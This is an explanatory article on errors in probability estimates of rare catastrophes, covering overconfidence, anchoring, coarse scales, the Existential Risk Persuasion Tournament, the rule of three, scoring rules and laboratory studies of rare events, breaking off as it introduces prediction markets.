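# Errors in probability estimates of rare catastrophes: overconfidence, anchoring and coarse scales

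## What makes an estimate of a rare catastrophe well calibrated?

An estimate of a rare catastrophe is the probability a person or institution assigns to a disaster that has seldom or never happened, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic from an engineered pathogen, a reactor meltdown or the extinction of humanity. Engineers, insurers, governments and philanthropists use such estimates to decide which dangers to spend money and attention on. Three errors distort these estimates. Forecasters are often surer than their evidence allows (overconfidence), they drift towards figures they have already seen (anchoring), and many treat 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 as roughly the same, "very unlikely" (granularity failure).

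### Beliefs, frequencies and odds

Probability here means a degree of belief, a number from 0% to 100% for how strongly someone expects an event given what they know. If a coin has landed under a cup, a person who hasn't looked can reasonably say there is a 50% chance of heads, even though the result is already fixed. A 0.5% chance of nuclear war next year is also a degree of belief based on someone's evidence. It cannot be a count of how often war breaks out in such years, because next year will happen only once.

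A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 1 in 100 of the events they put at 1% happen. If they give 1% to each of 2,000 separate events, about 20 should occur. If 60 occur, the 1% was too low, and if 2 occur, it was too high. Strictly speaking, calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single estimate of the probability of human extinction can't be well or badly calibrated. When people call such an estimate well calibrated, they mean that the person or method that produced it would, across many comparable risks, give probabilities that match how often those risks occur.

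A forecaster can be calibrated and still be of little use. Suppose 10 of 10,000 dams will fail this year. A forecaster who gives every dam a 0.1% chance of failing is perfectly calibrated, but this doesn't help an inspector with time to visit 1,000 dams choose which ones. Another forecaster gives 0.9% to each of the 1,000 oldest dams and about 0.01% to each of the others. If nine old dams and one newer dam then fail, this forecaster is just as well calibrated, and the inspector knows to visit the oldest dams. The second forecaster has better discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

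Percentages are an awkward scale for very small risks because every risk below 1% falls in the bottom hundredth of the scale. Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds p/(1−p), spread these risks out.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −0.95 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.00 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.00 |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −4.00 |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 1 to 999,999 | −6.00 |

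The step from 1% to 0.1% is ten times as large as the step from 0.1% to 0.01% in percentage points, but the two steps are almost equal in log-odds. Log-odds also match how evidence changes a probability. If a piece of evidence is ten times as likely when a disaster is coming as when it is not, it multiplies the odds of disaster by ten. This adds one to the base-10 log-odds, whether the starting probability was 0.01% or 10%.

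Estimates of a rare event can be overconfident in two directions. On an ordinary question, someone is overconfident if they say 95% and turn out to be right 75% of the time. Suppose the shared evidence supports a 0.1% chance of some disaster each year. Someone who says 1 in a million without further evidence is too sure that the disaster won't happen, since moving there from 0.1% requires evidence about a thousand times as likely if it won't happen as if it will. Someone who says 5% without further evidence is also overconfident, even though 5% sounds modest and still means "probably not", since that move requires evidence about 53 times as likely if the disaster will happen as if it won't. Answering 50% out of humility is worse than answering 5%, because it requires even stronger evidence.

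### Three ways to miss a risk of 1 in 1,000

A hypothetical disaster has a true yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, meaning that among a great many years just like this one, about one in a thousand would contain the disaster. No real forecaster could check that figure. Three people estimate it: the modeller, the borrower and the rounder.

The modeller has a detailed model of the hazard, which returns 1 in a million, and reports 1 in a million. The mistake is to forget that the model may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculation of this kind yields the probability of disaster only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability has two parts:

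P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

If a model puts the risk of disaster in a given year at 1 in a million, there may still be 1 chance in 100 that it omits something important, and 1 chance in 10 of disaster that year if it does. The possibility of a flawed model then adds about 1 in 1,000 to the risk, and the calculated figure hardly matters. Ord and colleagues use smaller doubts in their example. With 1 chance in 1,000 that a report's argument is flawed, and 1 chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is, a reported risk of one in a billion becomes just over one in a million. Allowing for error raises the estimate only because the reported figure is so low, and would lower an estimate that a disaster was nearly certain.

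Anchoring is the tendency for a number people have already seen to pull their later estimates toward it. For example, someone reads an essay that puts the risk at 5%, thinks about it for a while, and writes down 5%. It is reasonable to learn from other people's estimates when they rest on evidence one lacks. But if the reader publishes the borrowed figure as a separate opinion, it can start an anchoring cascade. The next person finds two sources at 5%, the person after that finds three, and soon several figures that all come from one essay look like independent agreement.

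The table of risks in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, is one obvious candidate for the start of a chain of estimates anchored on earlier ones. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, remarked that many people cite the table, although it holds one person's estimates across fields in which that person is mostly not a specialist. The table could therefore have influenced other people's estimates, though citations don't prove that it did.

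Granularity is how finely a forecaster, or an answer scale, separates probabilities. Granularity failure means treating small probabilities that differ by factors of ten or more as the same number. For example, a forecaster who never goes below 1% will give that answer for a risk of 1 in 100,000 and for a risk of 1 in 10 million. Avital Morris described one practical consequence in a post written with FRI. If nobody knows whether forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a cautious regulator has a case for treating every forecast of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001%, a thousand times higher, and for restricting the technology accordingly.

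If the disaster would kill a million people, the three errors look like this:

| | Yearly probability | Log-odds | Chance of at least one in a century | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 1 in 1,000 | −3.0 | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| Modeller | 1 in a million | −6.0 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Borrower | 5% | −1.3 | 99.4% | 50,000 |
| Rounder | 1% | −2.0 | 63% | 10,000 |

Which of them did worst depends on how error is measured. In percentage points, the modeller is closest, only a tenth of a point out, and the borrower is nearly five points out. In log-odds, the modeller is furthest away by a wide margin. Scoring rules, the formulas that grade a probability once the outcome is known, also differ in which error they penalize most. Someone who used the modeller's estimate to set a safety budget would spend almost nothing on a danger that kills an average of a thousand people a year. With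 the borrower's estimate, they would spend up to fifty times too much.

Readers also cannot tell from an estimate alone which error, if any, produced it. A published 1% might come from carefully weighing the evidence, from anchoring on someone else's 1%, or from a habit of never going below 1%. Distinguishing these takes experiments, or at least a setting in which many people answer the same questions and the organisers record what each person had seen beforehand.

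### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The main modern source of such answers is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June to October 2022. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the organisers had found no systematic survey of a large group on long-term risks, only scattered figures from individuals, think-tank reports and a survey filled in quickly at a conference. Definitions were also inconsistent. "AI risk" could mean anything from annoyance to extinction, so the team spent about six months settling the wording of its questions. In the final version, the team defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction.

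The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up part of the results with FRI. (Some of FRI's other posts swap the two counts, but the tables of AI forecasts list 88 superforecasters, which would be impossible if there were only 80.) Superforecasters have top records in short-range forecasting tournaments, where questions typically resolve within two years, such as who will win a foreign election or what the price of gold will be. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects.

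The forecasting had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate teams to discuss and revise their forecasts. In the third stage, FRI merged the two kinds of team so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasons. FRI offered prizes for accuracy on questions that resolve by 2030 and, for later dates, rewarded participants for predicting what others would say.

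FRI and Karger have reported the following medians for 2100. In rows about a single hazard, the experts are specialists in that hazard or the nearest equivalent.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Human extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
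| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% | 7 |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

A 6% chance of extinction by 2100 is roughly 1 in 1,300 a year if spread evenly, and a 1% chance is roughly 1 in 7,800. Participants did not expect an even spread. Rose Hadshar, in a post with FRI on the AI results, gives the superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction as 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050, so nearly all of their 0.38% falls in the second half of the century. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

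The two groups gave similar estimates for asteroids. If the experts were simply more fearful, or worse with small numbers, their estimates should have been higher there too. Karger concludes roughly that the groups agree where history supplies a base rate. Both groups also went far below 1% when they had evidence to work from, so these participants were not all rounding to coarse values. But anchoring could also explain the agreement, since people who look up the same published asteroid figure will give similar estimates.

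A median doesn't show how widely forecasters disagree. In the discussion under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, FRI staff disclosed that superforecasters' first-stage answers on AI-caused extinction by 2030 went as high as 21.9%, while the lowest answer at every stage was 0. One answer of 21.9% among 88 is enough to put the mean at about 0.25%, roughly 2,500 times the median. Unless they come from rounding, the zeros are stranger, because a probability of exactly 0 has no finite log-odds and no evidence could change the mind of someone who really held it.

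After four months of argument, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views, despite payments for persuasion (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). It is also hard to tell which group is more accurate, since accuracy on the questions resolved so far shows no correlation with views on long-run risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The experts were not a neutral sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to figures quoted in the comments on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and that movement has long given extinction risks unusual weight. The way FRI asked its questions may also have shaped the answers, since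 members of the public in a companion survey gave very different figures on two different answer scales. Karger acknowledges that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

The superforecasters' and experts' median estimates for AI-caused extinction differ by a factor of eight. If there is a right figure given the evidence the groups shared, the two medians cannot both be near it. At least one must be off by a factor of at least 2.8, the square root of eight, and the error is that small only if the right figure is halfway between them in log-odds. Either the superforecasters are too sure that extinction will not happen or the experts are too sure of an alarming number, and possibly both.

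Disagreement about the size of a risk matters less for some decisions than one might expect, because people whose estimates differ eightfold can still agree that the risk is underfunded. Hadshar reports that when FRI asked superforecasters and experts how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. But when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on any of these risks, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first in the survey after the tournament, while experts still put AI first.

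Other decisions depend on the size of the estimate. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asked whether speeding up science does more good than harm, given that it may also enable more people to engineer a pandemic. Clancy derived yearly risks from the XPT forecasts. The experts' figure for deaths was 20 times the superforecasters', and their figure for extinction was 140 times the superforecasters', so at least one group's extinction figure is wrong by a factor of at least about 12. On the experts' figures, in one version of the model, anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present-day welfare should not want science to go faster. On the superforecasters' figures, the health and income gains outweigh the risks unless one puts an extremely high value on that future. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' figures.

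## Why can outcomes not settle whether such an estimate is right?

The usual way to settle a disagreement between forecasters is to count how often the events they predicted happen. Weather forecasters can do this because every day brings a new result. For a disaster with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, collecting enough results would take millennia, and after human extinction no one would be alive to check the forecasts.

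### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without the event, one can ask how large p could be before such a quiet run becomes surprising, which by convention means a chance below 5%. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its probability is at most about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have done more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication.

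By the same rule, rejecting a proposed probability p as too high takes about 3/p trials without the event, or about 300 for 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. The XPT experts' median for human extinction is roughly 1 in 1,300 a year, so rejecting it would take about 3,900 years of survival.

Years without a catastrophe can only be evidence that an estimate is too high. An estimate of 1 in a million a year could be a thousand times too low, and outcomes would not count against it until the catastrophe happened.

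The rule of three gives an upper limit, which people often mistake for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discussed a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has reacted. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. But if a doctor starts by expecting the two agents to be about equally risky, the estimate after those 167 patients is 0.022%. This starting belief, called a prior, matters a great deal when the data contain no events. Even among priors that statisticians commonly regard as neutral, Winkler and colleagues found that the 95% limit for the new agent ranged from almost zero to 1.8%.

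Using the upper limit to be on the safe side can also understate a danger. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, about a third of the 5.3% chance given by a best estimate of that rate.

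### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, about 81 years ago. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/81, or about 3.7%, on the yearly chance of nuclear war. At that rate, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century would be 98%, and the record alone can't rule that out.

The record also does little to distinguish between the lower figures that people argue about. A run of 81 quiet years has a 44% chance of happening if the yearly risk is 1%, 92% if it is 0.1%, and 99% if it is 0.01%. The whole nuclear age so far should therefore only double a person's odds on 0.1% relative to 1%, and should hardly change their odds on 0.01% relative to 0.1%. Confidence in a figure in this range must come from somewhere else, such as a model of how crises escalate. The choice of prior also matters, since two commonly used neutral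 priors, updated on 81 quiet years, give risks of 1.2% and 0.6% for next year.

All of these numbers depend on the years being independent trials with a constant rate, which is doubtful. Arsenals grow and shrink, governments change, and one crisis can make the next more likely or make everyone more cautious. If the risk varies from year to year, the 3.7% limits only the average over past years, and next year's risk could be higher.

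Counting days instead of years does not add evidence either. The same period contains about 29,600 days without a catastrophe, which puts the upper limit at about 0.01% a day, and that is still 3.7% a year.

### Disasters that nobody could record

Estimates of extinction risk are also hard to check against the historical record, because anyone alive to examine it would find no human extinction in it, however high the risk had been. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) uses a toy model to show that survivors tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have prevented their existence.

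Suppose each of 1,000 planets had a 50% chance of a giant impact in its past. Only one in ten of the planets that were hit has intelligent life, while all the others have it. Then 500 planets have observers and no past impact, and 50 have observers and a past impact. Observers who survey all the inhabited planets would find an impact in 50 of 550 histories, or 9%, although the true risk was 50%. Ćirković calls the ratio of the true risk to the inferred risk the anthropic overconfidence parameter. Here it is 5.5, and when it is very large, the past is useless for estimating the risk. If an impact always left a planet without observers, the survey would find no impacts, whatever the true risk.

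This matters much less for nuclear war, if most nuclear wars would leave many survivors to record them. The 81 years without one provide some evidence about the risk, though it is weak. Some records also avoid the problem because they don't depend on anyone's survival. Impacts on the Moon kill nobody on Earth, so lunar craters can help show how often large objects arrive in this part of the solar system.

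### What a score does to small numbers

Forecasting tournaments score each forecast and average the scores over many questions, rather than testing each probability on its own. The two standard formulas are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. For a forecast q of a yes-or-no event, the Brier loss is (q − 1)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't (some definitions double it). The log loss, measured in nats, is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Lower is better for both. Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster minimizes their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe.

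If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected loss above that of an honest and fully informed forecaster is

Brier: (p − q)²

Log: p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the true probability is 1% and the reported probability is 0.1%, the Brier formula gives 0.009², or 0.000081. The log formula gives 0.02303 − 0.00896, or about 0.0141 nats. The table compares this error with others, including those the modeller, the rounder and the borrower made when estimating a risk of 1 in 1,000.

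| Truth | Report | Extra Brier loss | Extra log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 0.1% | 1% (the rounder) | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 0.1% | 1 in a million (the modeller) | 0.000001 | 0.0059 |
| 0.1% | 5% (the borrower) | 0.0024 | 0.0463 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.0216 |

Reporting a 1% risk as 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score by less than reporting a 50% risk as 51%, which worsens it by 0.0001. Swapping the true probability and the reported one makes no difference, because the penalty depends only on the distance between them in percentage points. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gave the example of an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A forecaster who calls it impossible gets a better expected score than one who says 1 in 400. Jewson wanted meteorologists to stop using the Brier score.

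MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains the difference through the curvature of the expected score. For small errors, the penalty is about half the squared error times the curvature. The curvature is 2 everywhere for the Brier score, but for the log score it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a probability of 50%, about 101 at 1% and about 1,001 at 0.1%. The log score therefore penalizes the same error in percentage points far more near zero than near 50%.

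The scoring rule affects which forecasts are worth correcting. Suppose a tournament pays $1,000 per point, and a forecaster has time to correct either a forecast of 60% that should be 70% or a forecast of 0.1% that should be 1%. Under Brier scoring, correcting the 60% is worth $10 on average and correcting the 0.1% is worth 8 cents, so a forecaster who cares about the money will correct the 60%. Under log scoring at the same rate, the two corrections are worth about $22 and $14. This is why Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed it for tournaments on extinction risks for much the same reason. They add that a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens can recover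 from the Brier penalty, but the log penalty is infinite.

The log score helps less than its reputation suggests, though. Its reward for accuracy also shrinks at lower probabilities: correcting 0.001% to a true 0.01% is worth 14 cents. And apart from the infinite penalty for saying zero, its penalties for underestimates are fairly light. If the truth is 1%, a forecaster who says 10% has an expected penalty about five times that of one who says 0.1%. In the table, the modeller's log loss is slightly lower than the rounder's, even though the modeller is out by a factor of a thousand and the rounder only by a factor of ten. The modeller's penalty is very large if the disaster happens, but disasters are so rare that the average penalty stays small.

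Some people think the scores for extinction risks should be lopsided, because underestimating such a risk is worse than overestimating it. Karger and colleagues oppose this if it means giving up proper scoring. They would rather collect honest probabilities and let policymakers decide how cautious to be, because readers will stop trusting forecasts they suspect are inflated. A score can treat events and non-events differently and still reward honesty. MacKay describes a proper score for an earthquake forecaster who reports a probability q, receives 1 − q whether or not there is an earthquake, and loses −ln q if there is one. Raising the forecast from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 reduces the forecaster's normal pay by about a tenth, but it cuts the loss from an earthquake from 13.8 times that pay to 2.3 times.

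Changing the scoring formula does not make up for a lack of events. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) calculated how often 10,000 trials would separate a forecast of 0.1% from one of 0.033%. They declared a winner only if the confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. When 0.1% was correct, there was no winner 79% of the time with the Brier score and 70% of the time with the log score. When 0.033% was correct, there was no winner about 85% of the time with either score. A threefold error is small in this subject, where the experts and superforecasters differ eightfold on the probability of AI-caused extinction.

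MacKay's formulas for luck and skill lead to the same conclusion. Over 100 questions with a true probability of 50%, a forecaster who is off by ten percentage points still has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one. Keeping that chance at 16% takes about 490 questions when the true probability is 1% and the mistaken forecast is 0.1%, and about 4,900 when they are 0.1% and 0.01%.

Average scores can make careless forecasts of rare events look skilled. Someone who answers 1% to every question with a true probability of 0.1% can expect an average Brier loss of about 0.001, which would be excellent on ordinary questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that platforms that rank people by average Brier score encourage them to pick such questions. To protect an average of 0.09, a forecaster should skip every question with a true probability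 between 10% and 90%, even when they know that probability exactly.

### Do yes-or-no forecasts measure the right thing?

Neither score accounts for how many people a disaster would kill. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, thinks this makes yes-or-no forecasts close to useless for large risks. His argument concerns quantities with fat tails, whose rare extreme values are large enough to dominate the average. In the standard model, the chance that a disaster kills more than x people is proportional to x^(−α), and a smaller α means a fatter tail. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied pandemics over the past 2,500 years and found that the number of deaths had an extremely fat tail, with an estimated α below 1.

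Taleb (2019) argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that a correct probability does not determine the expected loss. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a pandemic kills more than a million people. If the tail exponent α is 3, such a pandemic kills 1.5 million on average, and the expected toll from pandemics of this size is 15,000. If α is 1.16, it kills 7.25 million on average, and the expected toll is 72,500. A forecaster who says 1% is calibrated and gets the same score in both cases, though the expected toll is almost five times as high in the second. If disasters become rarer but much larger, their probability can fall while the expected loss rises.

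In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo used this problem to criticize superforecasting, and called the use of tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade". They wanted forecasters to use extreme value theory, which estimates the shape of the tail from the largest observations. They also warned against trusting averages. With a tail exponent α of about 1.13, it takes some 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations do for a bell curve.

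Philip Tetlock, whose research programme identified the superforecasters, and two co-authors replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) that their tournaments had never been meant to measure extreme risks. The US intelligence community funded the tournaments to improve its analysts' short-range forecasts, and the organisers chose questions they expected to have probabilities between 10% and 90%. On more than 400 of these questions, the programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than its rivals'.

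They see the two programmes as complementary. Any warning system has to trade missed disasters against false alarms. In their illustration, superforecasters who catch half of the real events raise false alarms in 16% of the other cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters who also catch half. Better forecasting improves this trade-off, and Taleb's arguments bear on how many false alarms society should accept. They also argue that Taleb cannot do without probabilities. People can imagine almost any technology ending in catastrophe, and a government that took precautions against every such scenario would have to ban genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. To avoid this, it has to judge some scenarios too improbable to act on.

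Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, rejected the proposed reconciliation. They said that skill at estimating the chance of passing a threshold provides no information about the losses beyond it. They added that a small error in a probability can correspond to an unlimited error in the size of the disaster. If the tail exponent α is 0.5, for example, a forecaster who is wrong about the probability by a factor of ten is wrong by a factor of a hundred about the size of disaster that has that probability. They also asked for proof that better probabilities help anyone, and doubted that refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would matter.

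Taleb's mathematics is right, but how much it matters depends on the question. Taleb says that the gap between probability and expected loss disappears when the loss is the same however far an event goes past the threshold. This is almost true of extinction, at least if one counts only people alive at the time. The XPT's other main category, a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, cannot kill more than 100%, so multiplying its probability by the threshold gives an expected toll that is at most ten times too low. The objection is much stronger for a question about a pandemic that kills more than a million people, because the worst case is about 8,000 times the threshold. Taleb acknowledges that casualties have a ceiling but treats it as too remote to matter, even though a question about extinction is about reaching that ceiling.

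Forecasters can also give probabilities for several thresholds, such as 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion deaths. If these probabilities are right, they determine the expected toll above the lowest threshold to within a factor of ten. But with a tail as fat as the one Cirillo and Taleb found, most of the expected deaths come from the largest and rarest disasters, whose probabilities nobody can check. So Taleb's objection still gives some reason to doubt the forecasters' evidence.

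Tetlock and colleagues have good reason to say that precaution involves probabilities. Taleb and colleagues limit their own precautionary rule to systemic risks that multiply, as contagious diseases do, and somebody still has to decide which technologies plausibly carry such a risk. It doesn't follow that tournaments improve those judgements. The programme's successes come from questions in the 10% to 90% range, and Tetlock and colleagues concede that its benefits may fall toward zero as events become rarer, though they say nobody knows at what point this happens. Each side also chose an example that suited its view of the programme's practical value. Taleb and colleagues chose a change from 15% to 17%, while Tetlock and colleagues asked what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 on learning that the chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%.

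Extreme value theory is also limited by the shortage of evidence. It can extrapolate from past plagues to larger ones, but only if the process that produced them still operates in the same way. Taleb and colleagues themselves warn that, because of global transport, the historical intervals between pandemics are a poor guide to the current risk. Engineered pathogens differ even more from the plagues in the historical record. Anyone estimating the risk from them has to judge how far 2,500 years of natural disease apply to it, and can't derive that judgment from the value of α.

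## Are rare events usually given too high or too low a probability?

Researchers can't check estimates of human extinction against past cases, but they can check estimates of deaths from botulism, upsets at racetracks, and the wars and elections that people bet on. These events are all far more common than extinction, so they can't be used to decide whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate for AI. They can show which way people tend to err when a probability is small. The results seem to conflict at first, because people overestimate rare causes of death, yet events they call nearly impossible happen more often than they expect.

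### Small chances in the laboratory

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked Americans how many people in the country die each year from each of 41 causes. Participants started from one true figure, such as the 50,000 annual deaths in motor accidents. They overestimated most of the rare causes and underestimated most of the common ones. Typical answers were around a hundred or more for botulism, which killed about two people a year, and in the tens of thousands for heart disease, which killed over 700,000.

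Rarity explains only some of these errors. Participants thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many. They also thought botulism killed more people than lightning, which killed about 50 times as many. Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed such errors to vividness and news coverage, which make some deaths easier to bring to mind. If this also happens with catastrophes, people will overestimate the probability of disasters they have seen in films and underestimate the probability of those that are hard to picture.

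People also overestimate the probability of extreme results in long runs of chance events. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *Subjective Probability*, asked students how often different shares of boys would turn up among a day's births. Some students considered 10 births a day, others 100 or 1,000. A baby's sex is close to a coin flip, so the share of boys in a large sample should stay near 50%. The probability of seven boys in 10 births is about 12%, but the probability of 650 to 750 boys in 1,000 births is below 1 in 10²⁰. The students gave nearly the same answers for all three sample sizes, so they overestimated the probability of extreme results in the largest sample by many orders of magnitude.

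The opposite error, giving a supposedly rare event too low a probability, appears when people estimate how wrong they might be. Alpert and Raiffa (1982), in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, asked business students to give ranges for unfamiliar quantities, with a 1% chance that the true value lay below the range and a 1% chance that it lay above. About 2% of the true values should have fallen outside the ranges, but about 43% did.

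Estimates also depend on how the question describes the event. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged the parts separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to all other natural causes, a total of 73%. For unnatural causes, the estimate was 32% for the whole and 53% for the sum of the parts, although the true share was about 8%. Listing the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, but it can also inflate an estimate that was already too high. A survey that asks separately about five routes to a pandemic may therefore get a larger total than one that asks about pandemics as a whole.

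People may act as if a rare event were more or less likely than they say it is. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered students a choice between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of 32 points. Of the students who read a description of the gamble, 48% chose it, compared with only 20% of those who had to learn about it by pressing buttons and watching the payoffs. This second group typically drew seven or eight times from each option, and a 10% outcome fails to appear in seven draws nearly half the time.

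Small samples are only part of the explanation. In *The Coexistence of Overestimation and Underweighting of Rare Events*, Barron and Yechiam (2009) had people make repeated choices and also estimate how likely the rare outcome was. Participants overestimated its probability but chose as if it were lower than it really was. Someone who puts the chance of a nuclear war at 5% and makes no preparations may therefore be reporting their belief honestly. Similarly, a government's low spending on a danger is poor evidence that its officials think the danger is small.

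### How noise produces both errors

Some of these contradictions come from how researchers sorted the answers. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, showed that random error in people's judgements alone can produce both patterns from the same data.

Suppose a forecaster assesses 1,000 separate risks, of which 900 have a true probability of 0.1% and 100 have a true probability of 10%. The forecaster correctly identifies 90% of each kind and mistakes the rest for the other kind. They therefore report 0.1% for 810 of the risks that do have that probability and for 10 of the risks whose true probability is 10%. On average, those 820 risks produce 0.81 + 1.00 = 1.81 events, so events reported at 0.1% happen about 0.22% of the time, more than twice as often as reported.

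The same reports can instead be sorted by the true probability. Of the 900 small risks, 810 were reported as 0.1% and 90 as 10%. The average report is 1.09%, almost eleven times the true probability of 0.1%.

| Group | Number of risks | Average report | Share that happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly 0.1% | 900 | 1.09% | 0.1% |
| Truly 10% | 100 | 9.01% | 10% |
| Reported as 0.1% | 820 | 0.1% | 0.22% |
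| Reported as 10% | 180 | 10% | 5.05% |

The direction of the error depends on whether "rare" refers to an event's true frequency or to the probability people give it. Lichtenstein and colleagues sorted events by the true number of deaths and found overestimates. Alpert and Raiffa sorted by the stated probability and found underestimates. A policymaker reading a published estimate knows only the stated probability, so the second case applies. If the forecaster in the example reports 0.1%, the policymaker should plan for 0.22%.

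The same rate of mistakes causes a larger relative error when the reported probability is lower. Suppose the 900 small risks had a true probability of 1 in a million. Events reported at 1 in a million would then happen 0.12% of the time, about 1,200 times as often as stated, and nearly all of those that happened would be large risks the forecaster had misjudged. Ord and colleagues' warning about flawed risk calculations rests on the same arithmetic.

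The size of the correction depends on how many large risks there are to misjudge. If only 1 of the 1,000 risks had a true probability of 10%, events reported at 0.1% would happen 0.101% of the time, and the estimates would need almost no correction. Nobody knows what share of catastrophic risks are large. People who think a technology probably belongs to a dangerous class will want to raise a low estimate substantially, while people who think very few technologies are dangerous will leave it alone.

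Random error can't explain all the laboratory results. In the example, the median report for a truly small risk is still 0.1%, because nine reports in ten are correct. In Kahneman and Tversky's study of births, even the median answer was far too high, so most of the students must have shared the error. Random error also doesn't explain why people rank tornadoes above asthma. The XPT's headline figures are medians too, so a few extreme answers, which could have raised an average, can't explain why the experts' median for AI-caused extinction is eight times the superforecasters'.

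### A million forecasts

Forecasting platforms show how accurately large numbers of people predict real events, often with money at stake. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. People commonly read a price of 7 cents as a 7% probability.

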